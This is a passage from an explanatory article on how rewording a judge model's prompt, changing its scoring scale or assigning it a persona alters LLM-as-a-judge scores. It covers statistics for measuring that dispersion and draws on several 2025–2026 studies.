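Changing the scoring scale can change a judge's scores, even though 4 out of 5 and 80 out of 100 are the same proportion. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by changing only the numerical range in the prompt. GPT-5-mini scored the same responses on thirteen ranges, and the researchers converted every score to a 0–100 scale. Compared with the scores on the 0–5 range, 14.2% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of the ranges were unusual, such as 0.74 to 1.48, but familiar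 ranges also produced shifts. Going from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 20% of scores by more than 10 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 4.8% on the mathematics test MATH-500.

Some ranges with odd limits produced the largest shifts. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those on a 0–100 range. The judge gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases on the 0–5 range, but on the 6.2–7.2 range it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80. It seems to have chosen a familiar round number over the maximum, so an answer that would have received 100 lost 20 points in the conversion. The range 1.3 to 2.04 shifted scores much less, because 2.0 is close to its maximum.

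When the judge scored on a 6.2–7.2 range, telling it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response brought its scores closer to those from the 0–5 range. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, which consists of difficult open-ended requests. A new numerical range is therefore not a rephrasing, and scores from two scales are not interchangeable even after both are mapped to the range 0 to 1. It is safest to copy the scale into every variant word for word, including the description of what earns each score.

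### Why perspectives are different

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the sky is blue and it replies with a good pun. A judge prompted to act as a literal reader gives the reply a 3 because it explains nothing, and a judge prompted to act as a humour critic gives it a 9. Both scores may be right, and their mean, 6, is not a better estimate of what either judge was prompted to measure.

The argument that dispersion sets a minimum for the error also fails here, because it assumes that all the scores are estimates of one deserved score t. With k perspectives, each perspective v has its own deserved score t_v, and the average squared error is

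[(x₁ − t₁)² + … + (x_k − t_k)²] / k.

This is zero if the judge gives the score that the answer deserves from each perspective, however far apart the scores are. But a spread across perspectives does not always reflect legitimate disagreement. A judge may change its score just because the prompt mentions a role, even when the role gives it no reason to.

In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) studied such effects in information retrieval (IR), or search. Their judges graded how relevant a document was to a query. The researchers added "You are acting as", followed by a role, before an otherwise unchanged standard prompt. The five kinds of role were someone interested in the query, an expert in its subject, a deliberately mismatched person, a checker of evidence, and a professional rater of search quality.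 For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, for example, the interested person was a single parent campaigning for education reform, the expert was a sociology professor, and the mismatched person was a designer of nightclub interiors.

The roles mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient and seldom turned a relevant document into an irrelevant one. Their effect on how search systems ranked depended heavily on the judge model. On one of the two datasets, a role moved a system an average of 0.8 places with LLaMA-3.1-70B as the judge and 5.2 places with LLaMA-3.1-8B. The largest move was 32 places. Some of the smaller shifts may be variation between runs of the same prompt, which can occur even at temperature 0.

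The roles did not reliably improve the grades. On the same dataset, Qwen-2.5-72B agreed slightly more with human graders under seven of the eight versions of the roles, while GPT-4o agreed less under all eight. Mohtadi and colleagues therefore treat personas as a stress test, not a source of better labels. That makes sense for this task because human grades provide an outside standard. A nightclub designer has no special insight into which documents answer a question about school tests, so if that role changes the grade, the change is evidence that the judge is less reliable.

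The pun translations in Taylor, Brikman and Awate (2026), *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions*, are closer to the example of the literal reader and the critic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote twelve French versions of an English pun. A judge model then ranked each set of twelve from four perspectives. The comedian looked for the funniest version, the linguist for the strongest wordplay, the editor for the most natural French, and the translator for the version that best preserved the original's humorous intent.

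The same candidate won under all four perspectives in 16.8% of Claude's sets and 5.4% of Gemini's. Four random choices among twelve candidates would all match in only one of every 12³ = 1,728 sets on average. Still, the winner usually depended on the perspective. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the quality of a pun has several aspects, which a single perspective would miss.

Some of the disagreement may have been noise, and the researchers found that the order of the candidates still influenced the judges even though it had been shuffled. But a later stage of the study provides evidence of a systematic difference. Three judge models chose among four candidates, one of them from Gemini 3 Flash, for each of 4,061 puns. The Gemini candidate won 21.9% of the time when only the comedian's rankings were counted, and 1.8% of the time when only the translator's were. Random variation would not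 produce such a large gap over thousands of puns. The gap shows that the perspectives reward different things, but not that the comedian's choices are funnier, and human evaluation was still pending.

### When to report a profile

If every answer deserves the same score under two prompts, a difference between the judge's scores is a sign of unreliability. Otherwise, the prompts represent different perspectives, and the evaluator should report a separate score for each perspective and test reliability by rephrasing the prompt within it.

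In the following invented example, two perspectives score two answers, with three wordings each.

| Answer | Literal reader | Humour critic | Standard deviation within each perspective | Standard deviation of all six scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 9 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 3, 6, 9 | 4, 6, 8 | 3.0 and 2.0 | 2.3 |

The judge consistently rates A as a poor explanation when reading literally and as a good joke when reading as a critic. A's six scores vary more than B's when pooled because the two perspectives give A such different scores. B has the same mean from both perspectives, but its scores depend much more on the prompt's wording. The evaluator should report A as 3.3 for the literal reader and 8.7 for the critic, and should not trust a score for B from any single prompt.

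When the evaluator has to choose one answer, the perspectives need weights. These should reflect the purpose of the evaluation, not how much the perspectives disagree. In the pun study, the best selection based on the translator's perspective scored 37.8 on the contest's public leaderboard, while selection by the comedian scored 24.0. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the leaderboard's automatic metric rewards preserving the original meaning more than being funny. Someone compiling a book of French jokes might reasonably choose different weights.

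### Two practical designs

Scale, a company that builds and evaluates AI systems, aggregates the outputs of three judges whose prompts are worded slightly differently but mean the same thing. It introduced this panel after finding that the metrics from identical evaluations could differ by 10–15% from one day to the next, which made it impossible to detect a 5% improvement in a chatbot. According to Scale, the panel reduced the variance of its results by at least half.

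Averaging three scores with independent errors would reduce the variance by two thirds, so a reduction of this size is plausible. But the reduction does not show that the different wordings were responsible, because averaging three runs of one prompt would also reduce random noise, and Scale reports no such comparison. Averaging also would not remove the effect of a change in the underlying model that shifted all three scores in the same direction. The design is cheap, however, and an evaluator who keeps the three separate scores as well as the aggregate can roughly measure their spread without more judge calls.

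Opinion fuzzing is a proposal to ask several models the same question, using several wordings and simulated perspectives, and to study the whole distribution of replies instead of only averaging them. It is meant for forecasts and other judgements as well as for scoring answers. It can reveal disagreements that a panel of three similar prompts would miss, but the total spread combines differences between models, wordings and perspectives. To separate them, the user has to record what varied in each call and include enough matching combinations. Running every combination of two models, two perspectives and three wordings twice takes 24 calls per answer.

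At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, 24 calls of 650 input and 250 output tokens cost about 23 cents in total. That is little for one important decision but adds up to about $2,300 for 10,000 answers. Having a language model choose the next prompts based on earlier results can save calls and may find disagreements faster. However, it concentrates the calls where scores differ, so the spread of the collected scores no longer estimates the spread over the whole pool of prompts. A model told to act as a humour critic may also not disagree with a literal reader in the way a real critic would, and more calls can't fix this.

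## Measuring the dispersion

After scoring every answer with every prompt, the evaluator needs to measure how much each answer's scores vary. Several statistics can do this, and the choice of statistic can change which of two answers appears more variable. The table applies seven of them to two rows of scores from earlier examples, both with a mean of 7.

| Statistic | Answer X: 8, 6, 7, 8, 6 | Answer Y: 9, 9, 9, 4, 4 |
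| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 2 | 5 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the mean | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Mean absolute difference between pairs of prompts | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the first prompt's score | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Flip rate (share of other prompts whose score differs from the first prompt's) | 75% | 50% |
| Share of prompt pairs with identical scores | 20% | 40% |

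Y is less stable by the first five measures, but X is less stable by the last two because they depend only on whether scores match, not how far apart they are.

### What each statistic misses

The standard deviation gives extra weight to outlying scores because it squares each deviation. In the row 7, 7, 7, 7, 2, the single 2 contributes 16 of the 20 in the sum of squares, but only half of the sum of absolute deviations. An evaluator who suspects that one prompt is faulty may therefore prefer the mean absolute deviation. However, the square of the standard deviation, the variance, can be split into parts that add up, so the evaluator can subtract repeat noise.

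Neither statistic describes the pattern of the scores. The row 10, 9, 7, 5, 4 has a standard deviation of 2.5, close to Y's 2.7, but Y's scores fall into two groups. It is worth checking whether the two prompts that produced Y's 4s have something in common, such as a stricter description of the judge's role.

The range depends only on the two most extreme scores, and it grows as the evaluator adds prompts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average range is 2.3 standard deviations with five prompts and 3.7 with twenty. Ranges from different numbers of prompts are therefore not comparable.

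Measuring deviation from a baseline prompt suits someone who already uses that prompt and wants to know how rewording it would change the scores. But the result depends on the choice of baseline. If Y's baseline were the fourth prompt instead of the first, its flip rate would rise from 50% to 75% and its mean absolute deviation from 2.5 to 3.75. Averaging over all pairs of prompts avoids this choice. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) does this for models taking tests, where each response is right or wrong, so every difference is 0 or 1 and the average is the share of pairs that disagree.

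The flip rate and the mean deviation can also rank judges differently. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report both measures for scores on a 1–5 scale in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one test on the benchmark FLASK, they added a reference answer labelled with a score of 5 to the judge prompt. Mistral Small changed 48.6% of its scores and GPT-4o changed 45.6%, but GPT-4o's scores moved by 0.72 points on average, compared with 0.62 for Mistral Small. Adding a reference answer gives the judge new information, so it is more than a rephrasing, but rephrasings could produce the same reversal.

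### One answer or a whole judge

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS), which Bellibatlu uses in *JudgeSense*, is the share of prompt pairs for which the judge returns identical verdicts. Each item in the benchmark gets only two wordings, so it contributes either 1 or 0 to the average. The JSS measures a judge's consistency on a whole task and cannot show which answers have unstable scores.

A judge with a JSS of 0.8 might have a 20% chance of changing its verdict on each item, so all items are equally doubtful. Or it might always change its verdict on a fifth of the items and never on the rest, so a user should distrust that fifth and can ignore wording for the others. An evaluator needs more than two wordings per item to tell these cases apart.

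To get one figure for the judge, the evaluator computes the variance of each answer's scores across the rephrasings, averages the variances and takes the square root. Two answers with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give the judge a standard deviation of √[(1 + 9)/2], or about 2.2.

Exact agreement also depends on how many replies the judge can choose from. On the *JudgeSense* coherence task, which uses a 1–5 scale, rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on average. When Bellibatlu merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop was only 0.074. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's chance-corrected measure of agreement, can penalise each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. Gemma 4 31B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 84.8% of items, and its weighted kappa was 0.94 because most changes were of a single point.

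### Subtracting repeat noise

Random variation between identical runs can account for much of the spread in a judge's scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times with nothing changed. Differences among scores for the same question, which the paper attributes to randomness in the judges' output, made up 44.7% of the variance.

To separate wording from repeat noise, Bellibatlu runs each item four times: twice with one wording and twice with another. The agreement between runs with the same wording is the repeat agreement, and the agreement between runs with different wordings is the rephrasing agreement. The main result is

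ΔJSS = rephrasing agreement − repeat agreement.

A value of −0.05 means that rewording the prompt costs five percentage points of agreement beyond what rerunning it costs.

This difference has a simple meaning in terms of probabilities. Suppose that for one item, the judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ², depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these two from the first gives

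−½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

The expected ΔJSS is therefore zero if the wording has no effect on the probabilities and negative otherwise. Bellibatlu points out that two prompts almost never produce exactly the same probabilities, so a statistically significant result below zero is unsurprising. The size of the result is what matters, and Bellibatlu treats a magnitude below 0.02 as unimportant in practice.

The formula also shows how a noisy judge can look stable. In the earlier example, a judge prefers answer A with a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another. If it always returns the more likely verdict, repeat agreement is 100%, rephrasing agreement is zero, and ΔJSS is −1. If it picks at random with those probabilities, repeat agreement is 52%, rephrasing agreement is 48%, and ΔJSS is only −0.04. The wording shifts the judge's preference equally in both cases, but the random picks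 hide most of the shift.

In *JudgeSense*, for example, one of the two DeepSeek V4 Flash entries had a rephrasing agreement of 0.628 and a repeat agreement of 0.630 on the coherence task, which gives a ΔJSS of −0.002. That figure suggests that rewording had little effect, but it doesn't show that the judge changed its rating on 37% of the items when the same prompt was repeated.

Bellibatlu found the same effect when running Claude Haiku 4.5 both with direct requests and inside an agent harness (software that runs a model as an agent), which sent the items in batches of fifty. With direct requests, the judge's repeat agreement on coherence was 0.998 and its rephrasing agreement was 0.792, a difference of −0.206. In the harness, they were 0.684 and 0.560, a difference of −0.124. The judge was less consistent in the harness on both measures, but its apparent sensitivity to wording, measured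 by the difference, was 40% lower. An estimate made with direct requests may therefore not hold for a judge run inside other software.

For this reason, Bellibatlu reports but does not interpret the 11 of 98 judge-task combinations with repeat agreement below 0.90. He set this cutoff after a pilot in which a wrong setting reduced repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of wording. The cutoff can bias the averages because repeat agreement is part of the quantity being filtered. Including the 11 combinations would change the average for coherence from −0.181 to −0.158 and the average for relevance from −0.034 to −0.039. The cutoff thus increases the largest effect and reduces the smallest, but it does not change the overall conclusions.

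The evaluator should measure repeat noise at the temperature the judge will use. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, setting the temperature to 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the repeat variance, depending on the judge. The judges' severity hardly changed with temperature. Messing recommends treating temperature, like the choice of judge model, as a fixed part of the design and reporting how the results change with it, because running more prompts at one temperature does not average out its effect.

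### An unbiased estimate for numerical scores

With numerical scores, the evaluator can subtract the noise from the squared gap between two wordings. Suppose each wording runs n times on the same answer, with sample means m₁ and m₂. Even if the wordings have no effect, the two means will usually differ by chance, and squaring the gap makes it positive in either direction. On average, therefore,

(m₁ − m₂)² = (true gap)² + (variance of a run under wording 1 + variance of a run under wording 2)/n.

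The last term is the noise left in the two means. Oesterheld removes it by subtracting an estimate:

(m₁ − m₂)² − (s₁² + s₂²)/n,

where s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances within each wording, dividing by n − 1. This needs at least two runs per wording. The result is unbiased, meaning that it would equal the squared true gap on average over many repetitions of the experiment.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, the means are 0.70 and 0.60, both variances are 0.04, and n is 10. The squared gap is 0.010. Noise alone would produce a squared gap of 0.08/10 = 0.008 on average, four fifths of the observed value, and subtracting it leaves 0.002. The corrected gap is therefore √0.002, or about 0.045, less than half the observed gap of 0.10. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the standard error of the observed gap is √0.008, or about 0.09.

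If the variances had been 0.06 instead, the estimate would have been 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002. The estimate can be negative when the means happen to be close together, even though a squared gap cannot. Replacing negative estimates with zero would bias an average over many answers upward. For example, if there is no true effect and two answers give −0.004 and 0.004, the average is correctly zero, but replacing the negative value with zero would raise it to 0.002.

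*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contains the derivation. It uses the estimator to compare how often a model gives in to two threats that should get the same response, with 20 runs per threat in each of 101 scenarios. The overall result is the average of the scenario estimates, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scenarios. Oesterheld applied the method to judges rating critiques on conceptual topics such as philosophy, to see whether more consistent judges were also more accurate. The 398 rewrites in that experiment reworded the critiques rather than the judge prompt, but the calculation is the same for two judge prompts.

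The estimator is for the squared gap because, as far as Oesterheld knows, no unbiased estimator exists for the absolute gap. Taking the square root converts the result to ordinary units but reintroduces some bias, so it is best to average the estimates before taking the root.

The method extends to k prompts. The evaluator averages the n runs of each prompt, computes the variance of the k averages (dividing by k − 1), and subtracts the noise that remains in them:

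variance of the prompt means − (average within-prompt variance)/n.

With two prompts, this is half of Oesterheld's figure because the variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. In the example above, it is 0.005 − 0.004 = 0.001.

Suppose a judge runs each of five prompts four times, scoring on a 1–10 scale, and the mean scores are 8.0, 6.5, 7.0, 7.5 and 6.0. The variance of these means is 2.5/4 = 0.625. If the average variance within a prompt is 0.5, subtracting the correction of 0.5/4 = 0.125 leaves 0.5. The standard deviation due to wording is about 0.71, compared with 0.79 before the correction.

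### Small numbers of prompts

A standard deviation from a few prompts is a rough estimate of the spread of scores over all the wordings the evaluator might have used. The table shows how rough the estimate is, assuming the prompts are drawn at random and the scores are normally distributed.

| Number of prompts | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
| --- | --- |
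| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 |

If five prompts give a standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could be from 0.6 to 2.9 points. Whole-number scores on a short scale are not normally distributed, so this range is approximate, but it is unlikely to be much too wide.

The problem is worse when the evaluator compares answers. Suppose 100 answers all have a true standard deviation of 1. With five prompts each, about 95 of the estimates will fall between 0.35 and 1.67, and ranking the answers by estimated stability will reflect only chance. For two answers with independent, normal scores, one variance has to be about 9.6 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio for X and Y is only 7.5, so their difference is not significant, even though Y's scores look far less stable.

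Scoring more answers improves the estimate of a judge's answer-by-prompt interaction, but it hardly improves the estimate of how much severity varies between prompts, because five prompts provide only five severities.

### Scores near the ends of the scale

On a bounded scale, the mean limits how large the variance can be. If the variance divides by the number of scores, then

variance ≤ (top − mean) × (mean − bottom).

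The maximum occurs when every score is at one end of the scale or the other. On a 1–10 scale with a mean of 5.5, the limit is 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, so the standard deviation can be as high as 4.5. With a mean of 9.5, the limit is 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.25, and the standard deviation cannot exceed 2.06. (Dividing by k − 1 raises these limits by about 12% when there are five scores.)

If a rephrasing makes the judge more generous, an answer that already has a 10 cannot score higher. An answer with a mean near 10 will therefore tend to have a low dispersion whether or not the wording affects the judge. Something similar happened in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which compared ways of prompting judges in several languages. When the judges scored reference answers, the means on two kinds of task were above 4.5, which left little room for the prompting strategies to differ.

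Dividing each standard deviation by the maximum possible at its mean shows the size of the distortion. On a 1–10 scale, a standard deviation of 1 is 49% of the maximum at a mean of 9.5 but only 22% at a mean of 5.5. The ratio is a poor replacement for the standard deviation, because the maximum approaches zero very close to either end of the scale, and a change in one score can then change the ratio greatly. It is safer to compare the dispersion of answers that have similar means.

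### Judges that give everything the same score

A judge that gives every answer a 7 is useless but has no dispersion, and one that gives almost every answer a 7 has very little. Oesterheld ran into this problem when generating judge prompts at random. Some prompts might contain only low-rated examples, which could lead the judge to rate everything low and so appear consistent.

Oesterheld divides the squared gap between wordings by the variance of the judge's scores across the whole dataset. Any variance between wordings can be scaled the same way. Suppose one judge has a variance of 0.25 between wordings and 4 between answers, while another has 0.01 between wordings and 0.04 between answers. The second judge's scores vary much less between wordings in absolute terms, but more relative to the differences between answers, with a ratio of 0.25 compared with 0.06 for the first judge. A judge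 that gives everything the same score has a ratio of 0/0, which is undefined, so it no longer counts as perfectly consistent.

For yes/no verdicts, kappa serves a similar purpose. If a judge says yes at random 95% of the time, its verdicts under two prompt wordings will agree on 90.5% of items, but kappa will be zero because chance alone explains the agreement.

Oesterheld also notes that dividing by the dataset's variance rewards a judge for spreading out its scores, even in ways that don't make consistency any harder. If the earlier judge that looks only at length gives 1 to every long answer and 0 to every short one, it has close to the largest possible variance when the two kinds are equally common, and its ratio is a perfect zero. The ratio also depends on how varied the answers are, as do the reliability coefficients that Zhu criticises.

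The division is useful for comparing judges or prompts on one dataset. It doesn't help when comparing answers scored by one judge, because dividing all their variances by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

### Centring scores by prompt

If the aim is to rank answers that were all scored with the same prompts, a prompt's severity should not count as instability. The evaluator can remove it by subtracting each prompt's mean score across all answers from that prompt's scores. Adding the overall mean back to every score keeps the results on the original scale. The standard deviation of an answer's centred scores then reflects interaction and repeat noise.

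In the earlier example with three answers, A scored 8, 6, 7, B scored 7, 5, 6 and C scored 5, 7, 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt means are 6.67, 6 and 6.33. After subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores, the standard deviations are 0.67 for A and B and 1.33 for C, so C's scores now vary the most.

The standard deviations for A and B don't drop to zero because C is a third of the dataset and pulls the prompt means towards its own pattern. If the dataset had 27 more answers whose scores rose and fell with those of A and B, the standard deviations would be 0.07 for A and 1.93 for C. Centring therefore works best with many answers.

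It also requires the judge to score the same answers under every prompt, or at least a random selection of them under each. Otherwise, a prompt's mean may be low because it was used on worse answers. In *JudgeSense*, each item gets one of ten pairs of templates, so different templates are used on different items. For this reason, Bellibatlu makes no claims about which templates are more stable.

An evaluator with several judges should centre each judge's scores separately, since a prompt that lowers one judge's scores may not lower another's. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Gemma 27B scored much lower than the other judges under a plain prompt without examples, but similarly to them under the other strategies. Across the study, the strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and the combination of judge and strategy explained a further 5.6%. These strategies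 differ more than rephrasings do, but rephrasings may also affect some judges more than others.

Centring removes only a shift that is the same for every answer. If three answers score 2, 5 and 8 under one prompt and 4, 5 and 6 under another, both prompts have a mean of 5, so centring doesn't reduce the variation between them. The first and last answers each keep a standard deviation of 1.4 across the two prompts, even though both prompts rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how widely they spread the scores. Dividing each prompt's centred scores by their standard deviation would correct for this, but it would also hide that one prompt separates the answers less clearly.

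### Item response theory

Item response theory jointly models differences in severity and in use of the scale. Testing organisations use it to estimate students' ability and the properties of exam questions from the same set of responses. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi et al., February 2026) applies it to LLM judges, with answers in place of students and versions of the judge prompt in place of exam questions.

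They use a graded response model, in which the probability that answer j gets a score of at least k under prompt p is

1 / [1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))].

Here θⱼ is the quality of the answer, which is the same for every prompt. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, so a severe prompt has high thresholds. The discrimination αₚ measures how sharply the prompt separates better answers from worse ones.

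Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, and a prompt has a discrimination of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4. The answer's chance of scoring at least 4 is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A more severe prompt, with a threshold of 1, lowers that chance to 50%. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 but reducing the discrimination to 1 gives 62%, because the scores then depend less on quality and more on noise.

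The model estimates all these quantities from the scores alone. Although Choi and colleagues call θ the genuine quality of the answer, it includes shared bias. The model also has no separate term for interaction, so if a wording affects one answer in particular, the effect looks like noise.

The study tests each prompt against three altered versions of itself:

- **Typos:** misspellings in five words to which a language model pays a lot of attention, such as "tsak" for "task".
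- **Line breaks:** up to three extra ones between parts of the prompt.
- **Synonyms:** replacements for five verbs or adjectives, such as "assess" for "evaluate" and "cognizant" for "aware".

Choi and colleagues then compute two statistics. For the first, C_V, they group the answers by the score the judge gave them under one version of the prompt and measure how much θ varies within each group. They average this over the groups, repeat the process for every version of the prompt, and divide the standard deviation of the results by their mean. If the four versions give 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22, C_V is about 0.08. They consider a C_V below 0.10 acceptable. The second statistic, ρ, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates, and they want it to be at least 0.7. A high C_V with an acceptable ρ suggests that the wording is the main problem.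 They interpret a low ρ as a limitation of the judge.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. C_V was generally below 0.30 for text but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for images. More detailed instructions often reduced C_V. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded, it fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for reasoning. But asking for reasoning raised C_V from 0.21 to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini.

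C_V measures whether the versions of the prompt are equally precise, not the dispersion of the scores they give an answer. If one version lowered every score by a point without reaching the bottom of the scale, the groups would contain the same answers and C_V wouldn't change. C_V could also stay low if each version misplaced different answers to the same degree, because every version would then group the answers equally loosely.

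The changes are also much smaller than most rephrasings. Choi and colleagues treat a full paraphrase as a new instrument because it can alter a model's output substantially. This makes sense for a team that will keep one prompt and wants to know whether a stray typo matters. It is less convincing as a general rule. If a paraphrase leaves the judging task unchanged, a change in scores is what a study of wording effects is meant to detect, not a reason to exclude the paraphrase. A judge that is unstable under small changes is unlikely to be stable under full rephrasings, but a judge that is stable under small changes may still be unstable under full rephrasings.

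### How many prompts are enough

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba et al., 2025) gives a procedure for choosing the number of prompts. It varies the prompts given to models taking tests, not to judges, and changes the formatting of the questions as well as the wording of the instructions. The evaluator first chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ. A sample of n random prompts is large enough if the mean and variance of its scores each have a probability below δ of differing by more than ε from the values for all possible prompts. *ReliableEval* suggests an ε of 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and a δ of 0.1.

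Nobody can run all possible prompts, so the procedure uses a large sample in their place:

1. Run a reference model, which can be a cheap one, on N prompts. Lior and colleagues use 100.
2. For each smaller number n, draw many subsets of n prompts and record how far each subset's mean and variance are from those of the full sample.
3. Discard the lowest and highest 5% of these distances.
4. Choose the smallest n for which all the remaining distances are within ε.

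The number of prompts required depended on both the model and the benchmark, so there is no standard number. If prompts are random draws and the averages are approximately normal, keeping the mean within ε of its true value nine times out of ten takes about 2.7 × variance/ε² prompts. On MMLU, Lior and colleagues found variances ranging from almost zero to 0.0031 across five models. With a tolerance of 0.01, a variance of 0.0002 requires 6 prompts and a variance of 0.0031 requires 84.

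The suggested tolerance of 0.01 is too loose for measuring dispersion. No variance in the main results exceeded 0.0051, so an estimate of zero would have been within 0.01 of all of them. Evaluators need a separate, smaller tolerance for the variance.

The same procedure could work for judges, with a pilot in which one judge scores a sample of answers under many rephrasings. Lior and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave a safe upper limit on the number of prompts needed for a larger one, but it is an open question whether a cheap judge could do the same for an expensive one. By the rough formula, if an answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, it takes 11 prompts to estimate its mean to within half a point nine times out of ten, and 44 to get within a quarter of a point. Five prompts are enough to notice that a judge is sensitive to wording, but rarely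 enough to tell which of two answers has the more stable score.

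## How much scores move when the judge's prompt is reworded

Some studies find that rewording the prompt changes many of a judge's scores, while others find that it hardly changes the ranking of the answers. Both can be true of the same judge. On a five-point scale, a judge often scores a quarter or more of the answers differently under two wordings, usually by one point. These changes need not affect a ranking if all the scores move together or if the evaluator averages many of them.

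### Five wordings of each prompt

Subasic and colleagues combined 12 datasets with six families of judge prompt, such as prompts for rating dialogue or checking an answer against a reference, to get 33 evaluation tasks. Five judge models scored each task under five wordings of its prompt, for a total of 825 conditions. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, all at a temperature close to 0.

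Their main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Here the raters are the five wordings, so a kappa of 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If a judge says yes to half the answers on a yes/no task, a kappa of 0.40 means two wordings agree on 70% of all answers.

Subasic and colleagues ran unchanged prompts five times on 100 items per model to measure how much the judges vary without rewording. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89.

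Rewording the prompt lowered kappa considerably, but the paper gives two values for the result. Its text reports a fall from 0.89 to 0.24, while its main table gives an average of 0.40. That average covers eight kinds of judgement and five judge models, with kappa calculated separately for each model. The paper doesn't define what the 0.24 covers, but it is close to the midpoint of two other figures in the text, 0.214 for yes/no judgements and 0.28 for numerical scales. Those figures may also count disagreement between judge models, since the table's average for yes/no judgements is higher, at 0.34.

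The averages in the main table conceal large differences between tasks and between judges:

| What the judge assesses | Scale | Average kappa | Range over five judge models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Correctness of an answer | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Whether a dialogue response is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
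| Whether it is specific | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Overlap in content with a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Whether a dialogue response is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Overall quality, with the MT-Bench prompt | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
| Whether a dialogue response is good overall | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

Rewording the prompt made little difference when Kimi-K2.5 checked answers against evidence (kappa of 0.90), but its kappa was only 0.15 when it judged whether a dialogue response was understandable.

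Some of the low values exaggerate the problem. If a judge says yes to 95% of answers, two wordings that agree on 92% of them have a kappa of only 0.16, because chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. This may well explain the low value for the dialogue responses, since on yes/no tasks the most common verdict made up 94.7% of those given under the original prompt. The 0.28 for MT-Bench does not measure the effect of wording alone, because its prompt variants name different criteria. Neither objection applies to the correctness judgements, where Qwen3-VL's kappa was 0.20. Across the numerical scales, no three of the five wordings produced the same score in 41% of cases.

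Subasic and colleagues also gave the reworded instructions to ten experienced human annotators, who rated 650 items, with at least three people per item. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the LLM judges. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the paper rescales the human figures to a range of 0 to 1 without giving the formula. If it mapped the usual range of −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, the 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The paper also cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines for human annotators lowered their kappa from 0.81 to 0.72.

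### Rerunning the same prompt can matter as much

The baseline of 0.89 holds only for temperatures near 0. When Subasic and colleagues ran the unchanged prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa fell to 0.39, about the same as the average of 0.40 for reworded prompts at a temperature near 0. At 0.7, running one prompt twice may therefore produce as much disagreement as changing its wording.

Noise can't account for most of the disagreement between wordings, because repeat runs near a temperature of 0 almost always agreed. Rewording and noise may both affect the same answers, those for which the judge gives two scores almost equal probability. The study does not report results for reworded prompts at a temperature of 0.7, so it doesn't show how much rewording adds to the noise there.

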